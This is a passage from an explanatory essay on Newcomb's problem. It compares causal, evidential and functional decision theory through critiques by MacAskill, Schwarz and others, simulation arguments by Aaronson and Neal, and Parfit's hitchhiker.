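In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) explains that CDT can avoid the contradiction by evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. The best disposition to take into the laboratory may be to one-box, while the best act after the scan is to take both boxes. This is coherent, but anyone who tries to adopt that disposition and then perform that act faces Kavka's difficulty.

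Passing the test also doesn't show that a reader models your reasoning. Suppose the staff only check a public register of people who have signed binding contracts to take one box. A CDT agent would pay to be on the register, even though nobody has examined how she thinks. If a reader fails the test because no promise you could have made beforehand would have changed the prediction, the staff are probably relying on a trait.

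*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) separates two questions that the test combines. The first is whether to act as you would have bound yourself to act. The post recommends resolving now to do so in all future cases, and compares this to telling yourself to get up early tomorrow. Someone who made this resolution before her scan could one-box without any theory of shared functions. The second is how your resolution would affect a particular reader's prediction. The post leaves this to the existing dispute between decision theories, but you need an answer to tell which commitment would have been best.

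### Readers that run nothing like your reasoning

MacAskill doubts that FDT gives the advice its supporters want in most Newcomb problems. The predictor might know only your nationality, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. It might know how you have behaved in the past. Or it might have painted the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave that box behind. None of these predictors runs your algorithm (the step-by-step procedure by which you decide) or anything like it, yet all could do better than chance. In these cases, FDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on the predictor's method.

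He reports that Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied that functional decision theorists could accept that you should take both boxes in these cases. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts this. Your decision can't change your nationality, so a Scot who understands the method should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000 for as long as the staff keep expecting Scots to one-box.

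This fits the result for groups A and B, where two-boxers did $1,000 better within each group. But it also means functional decision theorists can't treat the wealth of one-boxers as sufficient evidence for one-boxing, because one-boxers end up richer on average whether the staff go by nationality or model reasoning. They have to say that this wealth counts as evidence only when the money depends on the output of your decision procedure, so the theory relies heavily on that kind of dependence.

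A record of past behaviour could belong on either side. It might tell the staff about a trait, such as your habit of buying the cheaper brand of coffee, or it might tell them what you took when you faced the same boxes last month, which is an earlier output of much the same procedure you use now.

### Where a regularity becomes a prediction

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose some physical state, like the lesion, inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in their boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a person looks for the state and puts the money in when she finds it. MacAskill presumes that a functional decision theorist would then one-box, because somebody is now making a prediction, and he asks why a human intermediary should matter so much.

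Checking for a gene shouldn't count as modeling your reasoning, because the technician who does it does not work through your decision. FDT as defined doesn't imply otherwise. *Pragmatic FDT* considers a predictor of this kind and recommends taking both boxes and hoping for the right gene.

His other version of the objection is harder to answer. We could make the physical state gradually more complicated, until it became a full predictor that reasons about you. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

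*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that such switches exist and finds more than one. A functional decision theorist can add that every theory that compares expected values has switching points. EDT switches to one-boxing when R rises above 0.5005, and CDT does so when the chance that your choice influences the contents rises above 1 in 800. If the probability *m* rises gradually as the predictor improves, the advantage of one-boxing also rises gradually, from −$1,000 through zero. The advice changes suddenly only where the two options are worth the same.

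This reply needs a way to measure partial dependence. Under pragmatic FDT, you start from CDT's recommendation and look for processes that match your decision-making. You then weight each apparent match by the probability that it is real, and depart from CDT only if you expect to gain. The post applies this to a shrewd person who predicts you by gut feeling, and says you should usually take both boxes. That verdict is hard to reconcile with the weighting rule if the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one, because a good judge of character would surely have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting where your reasoning is heading.

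### Which algorithm a brain is running

Weighting by probability makes sense only if there is a fact about whether the laboratory's computer ran your algorithm, and MacAskill argues that there may not be. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. The two calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing abroad as it does here, but the same function if it marks positive numbers there. Nothing physical about either calculator changes with the interpretation. Whether the laboratory's computer ran your algorithm would likewise depend on how somebody interpreted its output, and so would FDT's advice.

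Pragmatic FDT allows relabelling, so two processes count as equivalent if you can turn one into the other by consistently renaming inputs and outputs, as you can with the calculators. The laboratory's program can report one-boxing with the word "one" or with a red light, as long as you can find out which signal goes with which decision.

A looser standard makes another of MacAskill's worries more pressing. Some process in the US economy might happen to match your decision procedure under a suitable relabelling, and you would then have to consider how your choice of boxes "changes" the economy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* excludes such matches by requiring that you can construct the mapping, test it and gain something by acting on it. Nobody has proposed such a mapping between a brain and the economy. A commenter on a later critique of FDT appeals instead to the philosopher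 David Chalmers's account of computation, in which a system runs a program only if its internal parts are organised to respond as the program requires, including to inputs it never receives. A chance match would almost never meet that condition.

The testing requirement also helps in judging a real reader. *Pragmatic FDT* suggests feeding two processes many different inputs to look for one where their outputs differ, and using randomised trials to find out whether a predictor follows decisions or something correlated with them. In trial runs, the laboratory could give half its visitors, chosen at random, a persuasive argument for two-boxing just before the scan. If the staff model reasoning, their predictions should shift about as much as the visitors' choices do, whereas predictions based on brain volume shouldn't shift at all.

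Passing this trial would show that the predictions respond to reasons. It wouldn't prove that the staff compute the same function as their visitors, because a device that detects how convinced people feel might pass too. Two visitors with different evidence about the laboratory could still reach different conclusions about what to take, which is consistent with pragmatic FDT.

### Supposing that your procedure had a different output

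FDT has a further problem even if the staff's program and your brain clearly compute the same function. To apply FDT, you have to consider what would happen if that function gave a different output, but it can't. If it outputs "one box" for this problem, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. MacAskill says that to imagine a world where that sum has a different answer, he has to imagine radically different laws of nature, since they rely on mathematics. Such a world might contain no atoms, and so no boxes or money.

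Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, develops the point. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive a larger one. In such arguments they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked this way, it would be true that the opaque box would be empty if your procedure recommended both boxes. It would also be true that the box would in that case contain a million dollars, or a round square.

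An agent could refuse to draw those conclusions, but then her probabilities would break the usual rules, because she would be certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. It is also unclear what else the supposition would change, since it concerns every run of the function at any place and time. If a different output here would mean different outputs in other decision problems, FDT might recommend an act because of its advantages in those problems.

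Schwarz shows how widely the supposition applies with a case that involves no mind-reading. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Here, people who follow FDT have worse lives than people who follow CDT. A commenter objected that the story could not have started, because the first ancestor to face the choice would have had no reason to think his own father had faced it. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between the generations to be certain.

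Yudkowsky and Soares regard reasoning about impossible outputs as a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason sensibly about unsettled conjectures, and an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor would have responded to a different conclusion. In their formal version of the theory, the agent starts with a diagram of what depends on her procedure, just as a CDT agent starts with a diagram of causes. But they admit that researchers can learn causal diagrams from experiments and have no comparable method for learning what depends on a procedure. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

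The comparison with conjectures is fair while you are deliberating, since you don't yet know what your procedure will output. You can ask what you would expect to find in the box if the output turned out to be "one box". But that question is about evidence and is already part of EDT.

Schwarz suggests the less exotic supposition that you are the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. Such people are possible, and the staff scanned you to find out what kind you are. But he doesn't accept the resulting theory. If the box in front of you is empty, he says, you would get nothing by taking only that box, and it is irrelevant that a different kind of person would have faced a full one. He allows that "you would get a million" can have a natural reading when the predictor is highly reliable, but that reading is less convincing when its reliability is 0.9.

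### The argument of 2026

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which restarted the dispute. It argues that functional decision theorists face a dilemma. If they require the predictor to share your algorithm, FDT gives advice only when the predictor runs an exact simulation of you. If they also allow similar algorithms, such as the laboratory's model of your reasoning, there is no fact about what the similar algorithm would output if yours, impossibly, had a different output.

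If FDT uses ordinary expectations instead, it evaluates one-boxing by how rich you would expect to be on learning that your algorithm one-boxes, which makes it a form of EDT. You would then one-box when the staff base their prediction on a gene, and give up smoking in the lesion case. Restricting the theory to what you would expect other algorithms to do doesn't help. Suppose a program checks whether Susan has the lesion and damages her health if she does. Not smoking is then evidence that this algorithm won't harm her, so she should abstain under the restricted theory too.

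A functional decision theorist will say that the program checking for the lesion isn't computing Susan's decision. That is surely right, but it relies on the notion of dependence that the critic wants defined.

Bentham's Bulldog also finds it implausible that the route matters when two predictive processes are perfectly correlated. Suppose one laboratory uses a gene test and another uses a simulation, and they make the same prediction about every visitor. Each visitor would find the same boxes full in both places, so it seems strange to take two boxes in the first laboratory and one in the second.

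The answer depends on what the simulation would have predicted if you had reached a different conclusion. If it would still have agreed with the gene test, its prediction doesn't depend on your decision, and FDT recommends taking both boxes in both laboratories. If its prediction would have changed with your decision, the two laboratories differ even though their records match. Similarly, two lamps might have been on at exactly the same times all year, although your switch controls only one of them. This illustrates FDT's distinction, but you can press the switch to find out which lamp it controls, whereas a visitor can't repeat her decision with a different outcome.

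*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, one of three replies that appeared within ten days, leaves the problem of impossible outputs to specialists and defends FDT's results. It argues that we should compare theories on problems where the predictor responds to what you do, without rewarding you for holding a particular theory or misleading you about which problem you face. Rigged problems cancel out, because each one that pays CDT agents has a mirror image that pays FDT agents. But Schwarz had already pointed out that the two sides disagree about which problems are fair. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because your winnings depend partly on the contents of a box, which you can't control.

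One commenter on that post doubts that FDT applies even to a person who reads your face to judge whether you will keep a promise. Such a person notices expressions that correlate with your decision in ways you can't control, rather than running your algorithm. The same doubt applies to brain readers, since a scanner might pick up signs of excitement about the visible $1,000 without modeling any of the reasoning that leads you to take it or leave it.

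*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes the most to the critics, agreeing that FDT as originally stated relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms. Its own rule gives clear advice about a faithful simulator and a gene test, but weaker advice about the imperfect models in between, which a laboratory is most likely to have. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the third reply, leaves open how to define dependence.

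### The same choice without shared algorithms

An evidential decision theorist can take one box without settling any of this, because she needs only the probability that the box is full given each choice. If that probability is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, she takes one box whether the staff's program runs her algorithm, a similar one, or something that no theory can classify. The foreign calculator is no problem either, because its display is just as informative once you know how to read it. She also doesn't have to suppose that a function has an impossible output, because she considers only two choices and hasn't yet ruled out either.

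Her reason for taking one box is also harder to undermine than it was when the staff looked up traits. In the trait case, a visitor who learns her group or notices a craving may already have all the evidence that her choice could give her. If the staff modelled her reasoning, the evidence she lacks is the conclusion she will reach. Even a complete list of her beliefs and desires wouldn't tell her that until she had worked through the problem, and by then she would have decided.

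Yudkowsky and Soares object that EDT makes agents respond to too many correlations. They imagine an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of reversing her choice, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a cosmic ray has struck her. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. The example shows that EDT can keep a bad habit going, but it doesn't explain how a sensible person would have come to believe that she almost always gives up an extra $99.

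Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the smoking lesion is weaker evidence against EDT than its prominence in the debate suggests. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

EDT and FDT still disagree about a reader that certainly uses only traits, if visitors don't know what their own traits suggest. Real visitors will rarely be so sure of the method. If you think there is even a 1 percent chance that the staff have followed your reasoning to its conclusion, one-boxing is worth $9,000 more than two-boxing under FDT. You would then one-box, as an evidential decision theorist would without asking how the laboratory works.

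## When the reader runs a full simulation of you

Suppose the staff scan you in enough detail to make one of Lewis's replicas, a simulated person in a simulated copy of the room. They let her think for as long as she likes. Their computer runs faster than a brain, so she finishes before you sit down. They fill the real opaque box if she takes only the opaque box in her room.

CDT seems to recommend both boxes because your decision seems to come too late to affect the contents. But if you can't tell whether you are the simulated person, you may be mistaken about the timing. She has your memories, she believes she has just left the scanner, and nobody has told her that she is a simulation. She also thinks her decision comes too late, but the staff are still waiting to see what she takes.

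At least two people reached this argument independently. The computer scientist Aaronson published it on his blog in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). The statistician Neal reports in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Both would take one box, and neither thinks a choice can affect the past. If you are the simulation, you choose before the staff fill the box.

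### Why a reliable predictor might need a copy of you

Aaronson argues in his post that predicting your choice is as hard as predicting everything else about you, because you could base the choice on anything in your head. He calls the task "you-complete", after computer scientists' use of "complete" for a problem whose solution would also solve every other problem in its class. In his example, a man facing the boxes remembers a summer-camp counselor who once scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, somebody would have to know about the counselor and foresee that the memory would surface and what the man would do with it.

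In a later essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) further argues that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you, and that we therefore have no right to call one the real you and the other a mere model.

One commenter on the 2005 post objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, and might need to understand only a small part of your brain to do it. Aaronson replied that you could choose to involve the rest of your brain in the decision. Another commenter doubted this, since people have limited computing power and can't really base a decision on just anything. The first commenter later pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether you knew and accepted it. Nearly everyone would then find the opaque box full, and you would do better to take both boxes.

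Aaronson's argument works for a predictor that would be right about you however you decided. It doesn't show that a laboratory needs copies of its visitors to reach an accuracy of 0.9, because few visitors count letters, and the staff could misread those who do and still reach 0.9. Neal (2026) also reserves the argument for very high accuracy, such as 0.9999. At that level the staff would have to foresee whether an old memory comes back to you, or whether your pencil breaks mid-calculation. You therefore can't infer from R = 0.9 that anybody has simulated you. But the staff might tell you that they have, and their accuracy might still be only 0.9, perhaps because an assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly.

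### What the theories recommend

Neal assumes that you know the staff run one simulation of each visitor, that you think you are as likely to be the simulation as the original, and that you want the original to get as much money as possible, whichever you are. The table shows what the original receives.

| | You are the original; the simulation took one box | You are the original; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the original will take one box | You are the simulation; the original will take both |
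|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in the first two columns and worse in the last two, so the dominance argument no longer applies. A causal decision theorist has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. If *s* is the probability that you are the simulation, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

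*s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

At even odds this comes to $499,500. It falls to zero when *s* = 1,000 / 1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001. A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand. R doesn't appear in the formula, because the effect of her choice is the same whatever her counterpart does.

Under EDT, the advantage at even odds is $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that your counterpart chooses as you do. That is $899,100 when R is 0.9. The figure has two parts. Your own one-boxing is worth $499,500 on average, as under CDT. It is also evidence that your counterpart one-boxes, which is worth another $499,500 on average if she does. Your choice raises the probability of that from 1 − R to R, so the total is

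$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R

The two theories give the same figure when R is 0.5, because your choice then gives no evidence about hers. As R approaches 1, the evidential figure approaches twice the causal one.

If the errors come from the careless assistant, one-boxing has a smaller advantage under CDT. Suppose the simulation always chooses as you do, but the assistant fills one box in ten wrongly. If you are the simulation, taking one box then raises the chance that the box is full from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth $800,000 instead of $1,000,000. If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, the advantage is $399,500, so CDT still recommends one-boxing.

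It is doubtful whether this is still a Newcomb problem. If you might be the simulation, you can't be sure that the large prize is beyond your influence, so the case fails the independence question on the checklist. It also fails Bermúdez's requirement that EDT and CDT disagree. Many people feel most strongly that they should one-box when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal concludes that if only a simulation could be that accurate, this intuition doesn't support EDT over CDT, because both recommend one-boxing.

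### If the staff simulate only some visitors

Neal sets aside visitors who merely suspect that the staff have simulated them, but *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a case of this kind. Its predictor simulates half the choosers and decides at random whether to fill the box for the others, so it is right 75 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent accuracy this way, the laboratory would simulate 80 percent of visitors and toss a coin for the rest.

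The probability that you are a simulation, *s*, depends on a dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a woman is woken once, or twice with no memory of the first time. "Halfers" would say that finding yourself in front of the boxes is no evidence about whether the staff ran a simulation. They keep the probability that the staff ran one at 0.8 and split it equally between your being the simulation and your being the original, which gives *s* = 0.4. "Thirders" count everybody who has this experience. For every 100 originals there are 80 simulations, so *s* = 80/180, or about 0.44. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $399,400 more than two-boxing to a halfer and about $443,900 more to a thirder.

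A thirder and a halfer would both take one box on a much weaker suspicion that the staff simulate visitors. The thirder should do so if the chance exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the halfer if it exceeds about 1 in 500.

The thirder's figure also matches what you would have wanted beforehand. On average, 1.8 people face the boxes for each visitor, and multiplying the thirder's exact figure by 1.8 gives $799,000, the value of binding yourself to one box before the scan. Cooper and colleagues build on a similar general result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. If other things depend on your policy only through exact copies of you, the best policy to have chosen in advance is always one that a causal thirder can endorse.

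Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that don't simulate anyone. They suggest that if something will act exactly as you do, perhaps you should reason as though you might be that thing. Their method can reproduce the best advance policy, at least approximately, if the prediction varies smoothly with your probability of one-boxing. It doesn't cover abrupt responses, such as Nozick's predictor leaving the box empty for anyone who randomizes.

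The suggestion is harder to accept than the original argument because a page of calculations that correctly predicts your choice, unlike a simulated person, has no experience you could mistake for your own. Assigning a probability to being that page looks like a way to get CDT to give the desired answer.

### Three imperfect simulations

The argument might suggest that you and your simulation are one chooser acting in two places at once. Neal tests this by giving the staff a less reliable method. They can't measure your brain perfectly, so they run three simulations, each with some randomness, and fill the box if at least two of them take one box. You know this, and you can randomize your own decision.

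With a single simulation, randomizing doesn't help. If you and the simulation each take one box with probability *p*, your expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 1. Aaronson's post gives the same formula for a predictor who knows your probabilities but not how your coin will land.

With three simulations, the probability that a majority take one box is

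*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

and the original expects $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

6,000,000 × *p*(1 − *p*) = 1,000

The solution with the highest payoff is *p* = 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about one time in 6,000. The expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. The original occasionally picks up the extra $1,000, which is worth about 17 cents on average. The box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes in the same session, which happens so rarely that the average loss is about 8 cents.

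You reach the same probability if you reason from inside the room. There are three simulations and one original, so the chance that you are the original is 1/4. Your choice as a simulation matters only if the other two simulations disagree with each other, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero at *p* = 0.99983. Taking both boxes is better above that value and taking one is better just below it, so you have no reason to move away from it. EDT and CDT give the same formula because Neal assumes that the other versions of you share your probability and that how your own coin lands tells you nothing about theirs.

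Eight cents is enough to make Neal's point. If all four of you had to act identically, you could only all take one box or all take both, and neither is the best available plan. The best plan works because the copies share a policy but can act differently, so one can take both boxes while the others take one. This refutes the idea that you and your copies necessarily do the same thing, but a functional decision theorist can accept this result by saying that her decision procedure sets the probability of each act.

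The formula also shows a problem for CDT. If you are certain that the other three will all take one box, or that they will all take both, your choice as a simulation can't change the majority, and one-boxing is worth $250 less than two-boxing. A causal decision theorist who starts out certain that the others will take both boxes will therefore take both herself. So will her copies, and the original will leave with $1,000, because nothing in her reasoning would lead her to the better plan. An evidential decision theorist who treats her choice of *p* as evidence about theirs would choose 0.99983.

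### Whether a simulation would care about the original's money

The staff will presumably switch the simulation off soon after she chooses, and she will never spend a dollar. If she cares only about herself, her choice doesn't matter to her. Neal accepts that you should then decide as if you were the original, since your choice makes a difference to you only if you are. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, as usual.

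He thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the original and is never sure that she isn't the original. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent, because who you are changes from minute to minute. If you cared only about the person you are now, you would have no reason to care about your own future.

That last argument goes too far. You will become your future self, but the simulation won't become the original, because their lives separated at the scan. A person could coherently care only about whoever she will become. But even a little concern for the original is enough to justify taking one box. At even odds of being the simulation, a causal decision theorist should still take one box if, as a simulation, she would value a dollar for the original more than a thousandth as much as the original values it herself. Neal's 2006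 paper also mentions a case in which selfishness doesn't matter. If you had already planned to give the money to charity, you have the same reason to want the box full whether you are the original or the simulation.

You might also worry that there is no original, only simulations run by the staff with no real boxes or money. Neal admits this would be a serious concern in practice but leaves it out of his analysis. With these payoffs, it wouldn't change the comparison, because your choice would then gain or lose nothing.

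### Whether the simulation would be conscious

You can wonder whether you are the simulation only if a simulation can have experiences. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on the role it plays, not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person thinking about the boxes has the same experiences as the person.

If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a "zombie", which behaves like you without experiencing anything. You know that you have experiences, so you know that you are the original. Neal thinks you should then treat the prediction like one based on your traits, and take both boxes.

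This reply is awkward because the zombie would still reason as you do. Aaronson imagines a chooser who pinches himself to prove that he is real, and notes that the simulated double does the same. Similarly, if you decide to take both boxes because you are conscious and so must be the original, the zombie will take both boxes for the same reason, and the staff will have left your box empty. A causal decision theorist will answer that it was already empty, which returns the two sides to their usual dispute. For a functional decision theorist, consciousness doesn't matter, because the simulation follows your decision procedure either way.

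Stuart (2021), in *Outside the Box*, reports a proposal by Patrick Hayden and Noah Shutty of Stanford University that would let the staff predict your choice without creating anyone. It uses counterfactual quantum computation, which infers the result of a computation without performing it. The method derives from a thought experiment in which a physicist finds out whether a bomb works without setting it off. If the staff could use it to learn what a simulation of you would take, no simulated person would have existed, so you would know that you were the original. CDT would again recommend both boxes, while EDT would still recommend one.

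The proposal is a thought experiment, and nobody is close to doing this with a brain. But it does show that an accurate prediction isn't enough for Aaronson's argument, because the staff must have got their answer by running the simulation. In practice, a causal decision theorist would also have to be very sure that the staff didn't run an ordinary simulation before she took both boxes. If she is a thirder, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 that they did is enough for her to take one box.

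### Whether physics allows the copy

If physics were classical, the staff could in principle predict you as Schmidt's dwarfs do, by measuring every particle in your body. They would also have to simulate the room, seal it off from outside, and finish the simulation before you started deliberating. Neal notes that if their computer were too slow, they could put you in a strong gravitational field so that time passed more slowly for you.

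Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. Nobody knows whether thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, such as the strengths of its connections, but if it does, the staff might only need to measure those rather than copy the brain perfectly. Neal guesses that the staff could in principle create a conscious being very like you, but that for some visitors it would quite often choose differently than the visitor would.

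Aaronson asks what it would take for a quantum event to change a decision. The brain might absorb a single photon that shifts a few molecules near one of the channels that control whether a neuron fires. That channel might open, the neuron might fire, and other neurons might follow. He doesn't know whether this happens, how long it would take, or whether the photon would have other effects that a predictor could measure instead. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying it was unknown how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events.

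Ordinary randomness wouldn't defeat the predictor, because staff who knew your probability of one-boxing could fill the box with that same probability. Aaronson is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability, where no measurement that left you intact could reveal even the probabilities. He would welcome this, since it would spare us many puzzles about copied minds, but he warns that our discomfort with those puzzles isn't evidence that minds can't be copied.

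These limits are a bigger problem for near-perfect accuracy than for the argument for one-boxing. A rough copy would still believe that she had just left the scanner, and the staff would still fill the box according to her choice. If you are equally likely to be the copy or the original, one-boxing has an expected advantage of $499,500 under CDT, however often her choice differs from yours. The argument fails only if the copy is so poor that her experience is noticeably unlike yours, because you could then tell that you were the original.

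### Whether this rescues causal decision theory

Aaronson's post presents the argument as a way to take the million while believing that the future doesn't affect the past. Some one-boxers who reject CDT reply that uncertainty about who you are doesn't make this possible in every case.

They first point out that it doesn't help a person who cares only about herself, and CDT is supposed to advise selfish people too. Their main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which you and an exact copy of you, both selfish, play in matching rooms. Even if you have no idea which of you is the copy, CDT recommends taking the $1,000 whichever you are, so you both end up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

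The staff could remove your uncertainty about which room you are in by painting one door green and the other blue. If the color made almost no difference to how you reasoned, your choices would still match nearly every time. People who think it absurd to take the $1,000 here will think so whether or not you know your room.

They also deny that accurate prediction always requires a simulation, since a predictor might use genes or the behavior of similar people. They doubt that the argument explains why anyone wants to one-box. People who favor one box usually do so because they expect to leave with a million dollars, not because they think they might be inside a computer.

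These objections succeed against anyone who wants a causal justification for one-boxing in every case. They are less of a problem for Neal, who doesn't want one. He would take both boxes when the staff predict from traits, one box when they run a simulation, and the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, and he thinks CDT is right each time. But he has to say that one-boxers in the simulation case have mostly reached the right answer for the wrong reason. That is possible, but it weakens his claim about intuitions. If people become more confident in one-boxing as the predictor becomes more accurate, but never think about simulations, then the fact that high accuracy requires a simulation can't easily explain their confidence.

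### Programs that can be copied exactly

The limits on copying brains don't apply to a program on an ordinary digital computer, so the reader that Aaronson and Neal describe would need no new physics to predict one. Neal points out that a predictor could duplicate the full state of an artificial intelligence, run the duplicate on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and get a perfect prediction before the original "entered" the room.

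Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for the program is the same as for a person. His calculation gives you an even chance of being the simulation, which presupposes that there are two of you. If two computers run the same program with identical inputs, it isn't clear whether there are two conscious beings or one. If there are two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also contain two. If there is only one, a barely perceptible change to the colors in one environment might create a second. Neal leaves these questions open and wonders whether the answers matter.

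With the laboratory's payoffs, whether the original and the simulation are two beings or one affects the size of the advantage from one-boxing, but apparently not the advice. If there are two beings, and both want the original to get the money, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more to each of them under CDT. If there is one being whose single decision controls both computers, that decision both fills the box and determines what the original takes, so one-boxing is worth $999,000 more. The case is different for a program that cares only about its own run, and it would first have to settle whether the two runs belong to separate beings.

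## When you see what the reader did before you choose

In the cases so far, the staff hid what they did until you had chosen, but you might also see what a reader did before you choose. The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. The reader is a driver who judges whether you are lying.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you are dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take you to the city if you agree to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

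Suppose you follow CDT and care only about your own survival and money. Once you are in the city, paying would cost you $1,000 and gain you nothing, because nothing you do there can put you back in the desert, so you would keep the money. You can work out in the desert that you won't pay. The driver leaves if you admit this, and if you say you will pay, she almost certainly notices that you are lying and leaves. EDT also tells you not to pay, because once you are safe, paying would only be evidence that you are $1,000 poorer.

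If being left behind counts as $0 and the driver is also right about 99 percent of people who would pay, someone who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and someone who wouldn't can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Being someone who would pay is better whenever the driver's accuracy is above 0.50025. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online explanation of the problem, notes that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces might be enough.

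Strictly, a lie detector detects what you now believe you will do later. A traveller who sincerely expects to pay but changes her mind in the city gets the ride and keeps her money, like someone who decides after midnight not to drink Kavka's toxin. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agents know what they would do on arrival.

### The laboratory with glass boxes

Suppose the laboratory replaces its opaque box with a glass one. The staff put the million in if they expect you to take only that box when you see it full. You walk in and see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version of Newcomb's problem to Gary Drescher.

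The words "on seeing it full" matter because your choice can depend on the boxes' contents when you can see them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) includes a similar condition. Schwarz describes a demon who predicts only whether you will take one box. A visitor who took both boxes when the million was there, and only the empty box when it wasn't, would prove this demon wrong every time. Under the longer rule, the staff should leave her box empty, because she would take both on seeing it full.

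Yudkowsky and Soares say that leaving the $1,000 in front of a full glass box is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The elements of the two problems correspond as follows.

| Hitchhiker | Glass boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver judges whether you are lying | The staff scan your brain |
| She expects you to pay on reaching the city | They expect you to leave the $1,000 on seeing the box full |
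| She rescues you, which is worth $1,000,000 | They put in $1,000,000 |
| You are in the city | You see the full box |
| You pay $1,000 | You leave $1,000 behind |
| She leaves you in the desert | They leave the box empty |

The payoffs also match. A rescued traveller ends up with $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she doesn't, and a traveller left behind gets nothing. In the laboratory, a visitor who sees a full box gets $1,000,000 if she leaves the visible $1,000 and $1,001,000 if she takes it, and a visitor who sees an empty box gets $1,000 if she takes the visible money. Each of these outcomes is worth exactly $1,000 more than the traveller's, and that uniform difference can't affect what anyone should do. The claim of equivalence is therefore correct, given the stipulated payoffs.

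Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because the most vivid image is death in the desert in one story and the money in the other, or because the hitchhiker's debt has moral overtones. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But the moral difference may be more than framing. You gave the driver your word and she saved your life. If cheating her would bother you more than losing $1,000, CDT also tells you to pay once you reach the city. You have promised the laboratory staff nothing, so feeling that you should pay the driver is little reason to leave money in the laboratory.

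Schwarz's view fits this explanation. If he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to other people. Such an agent would presumably pay the driver, but Schwarz says it would still take both glass boxes.

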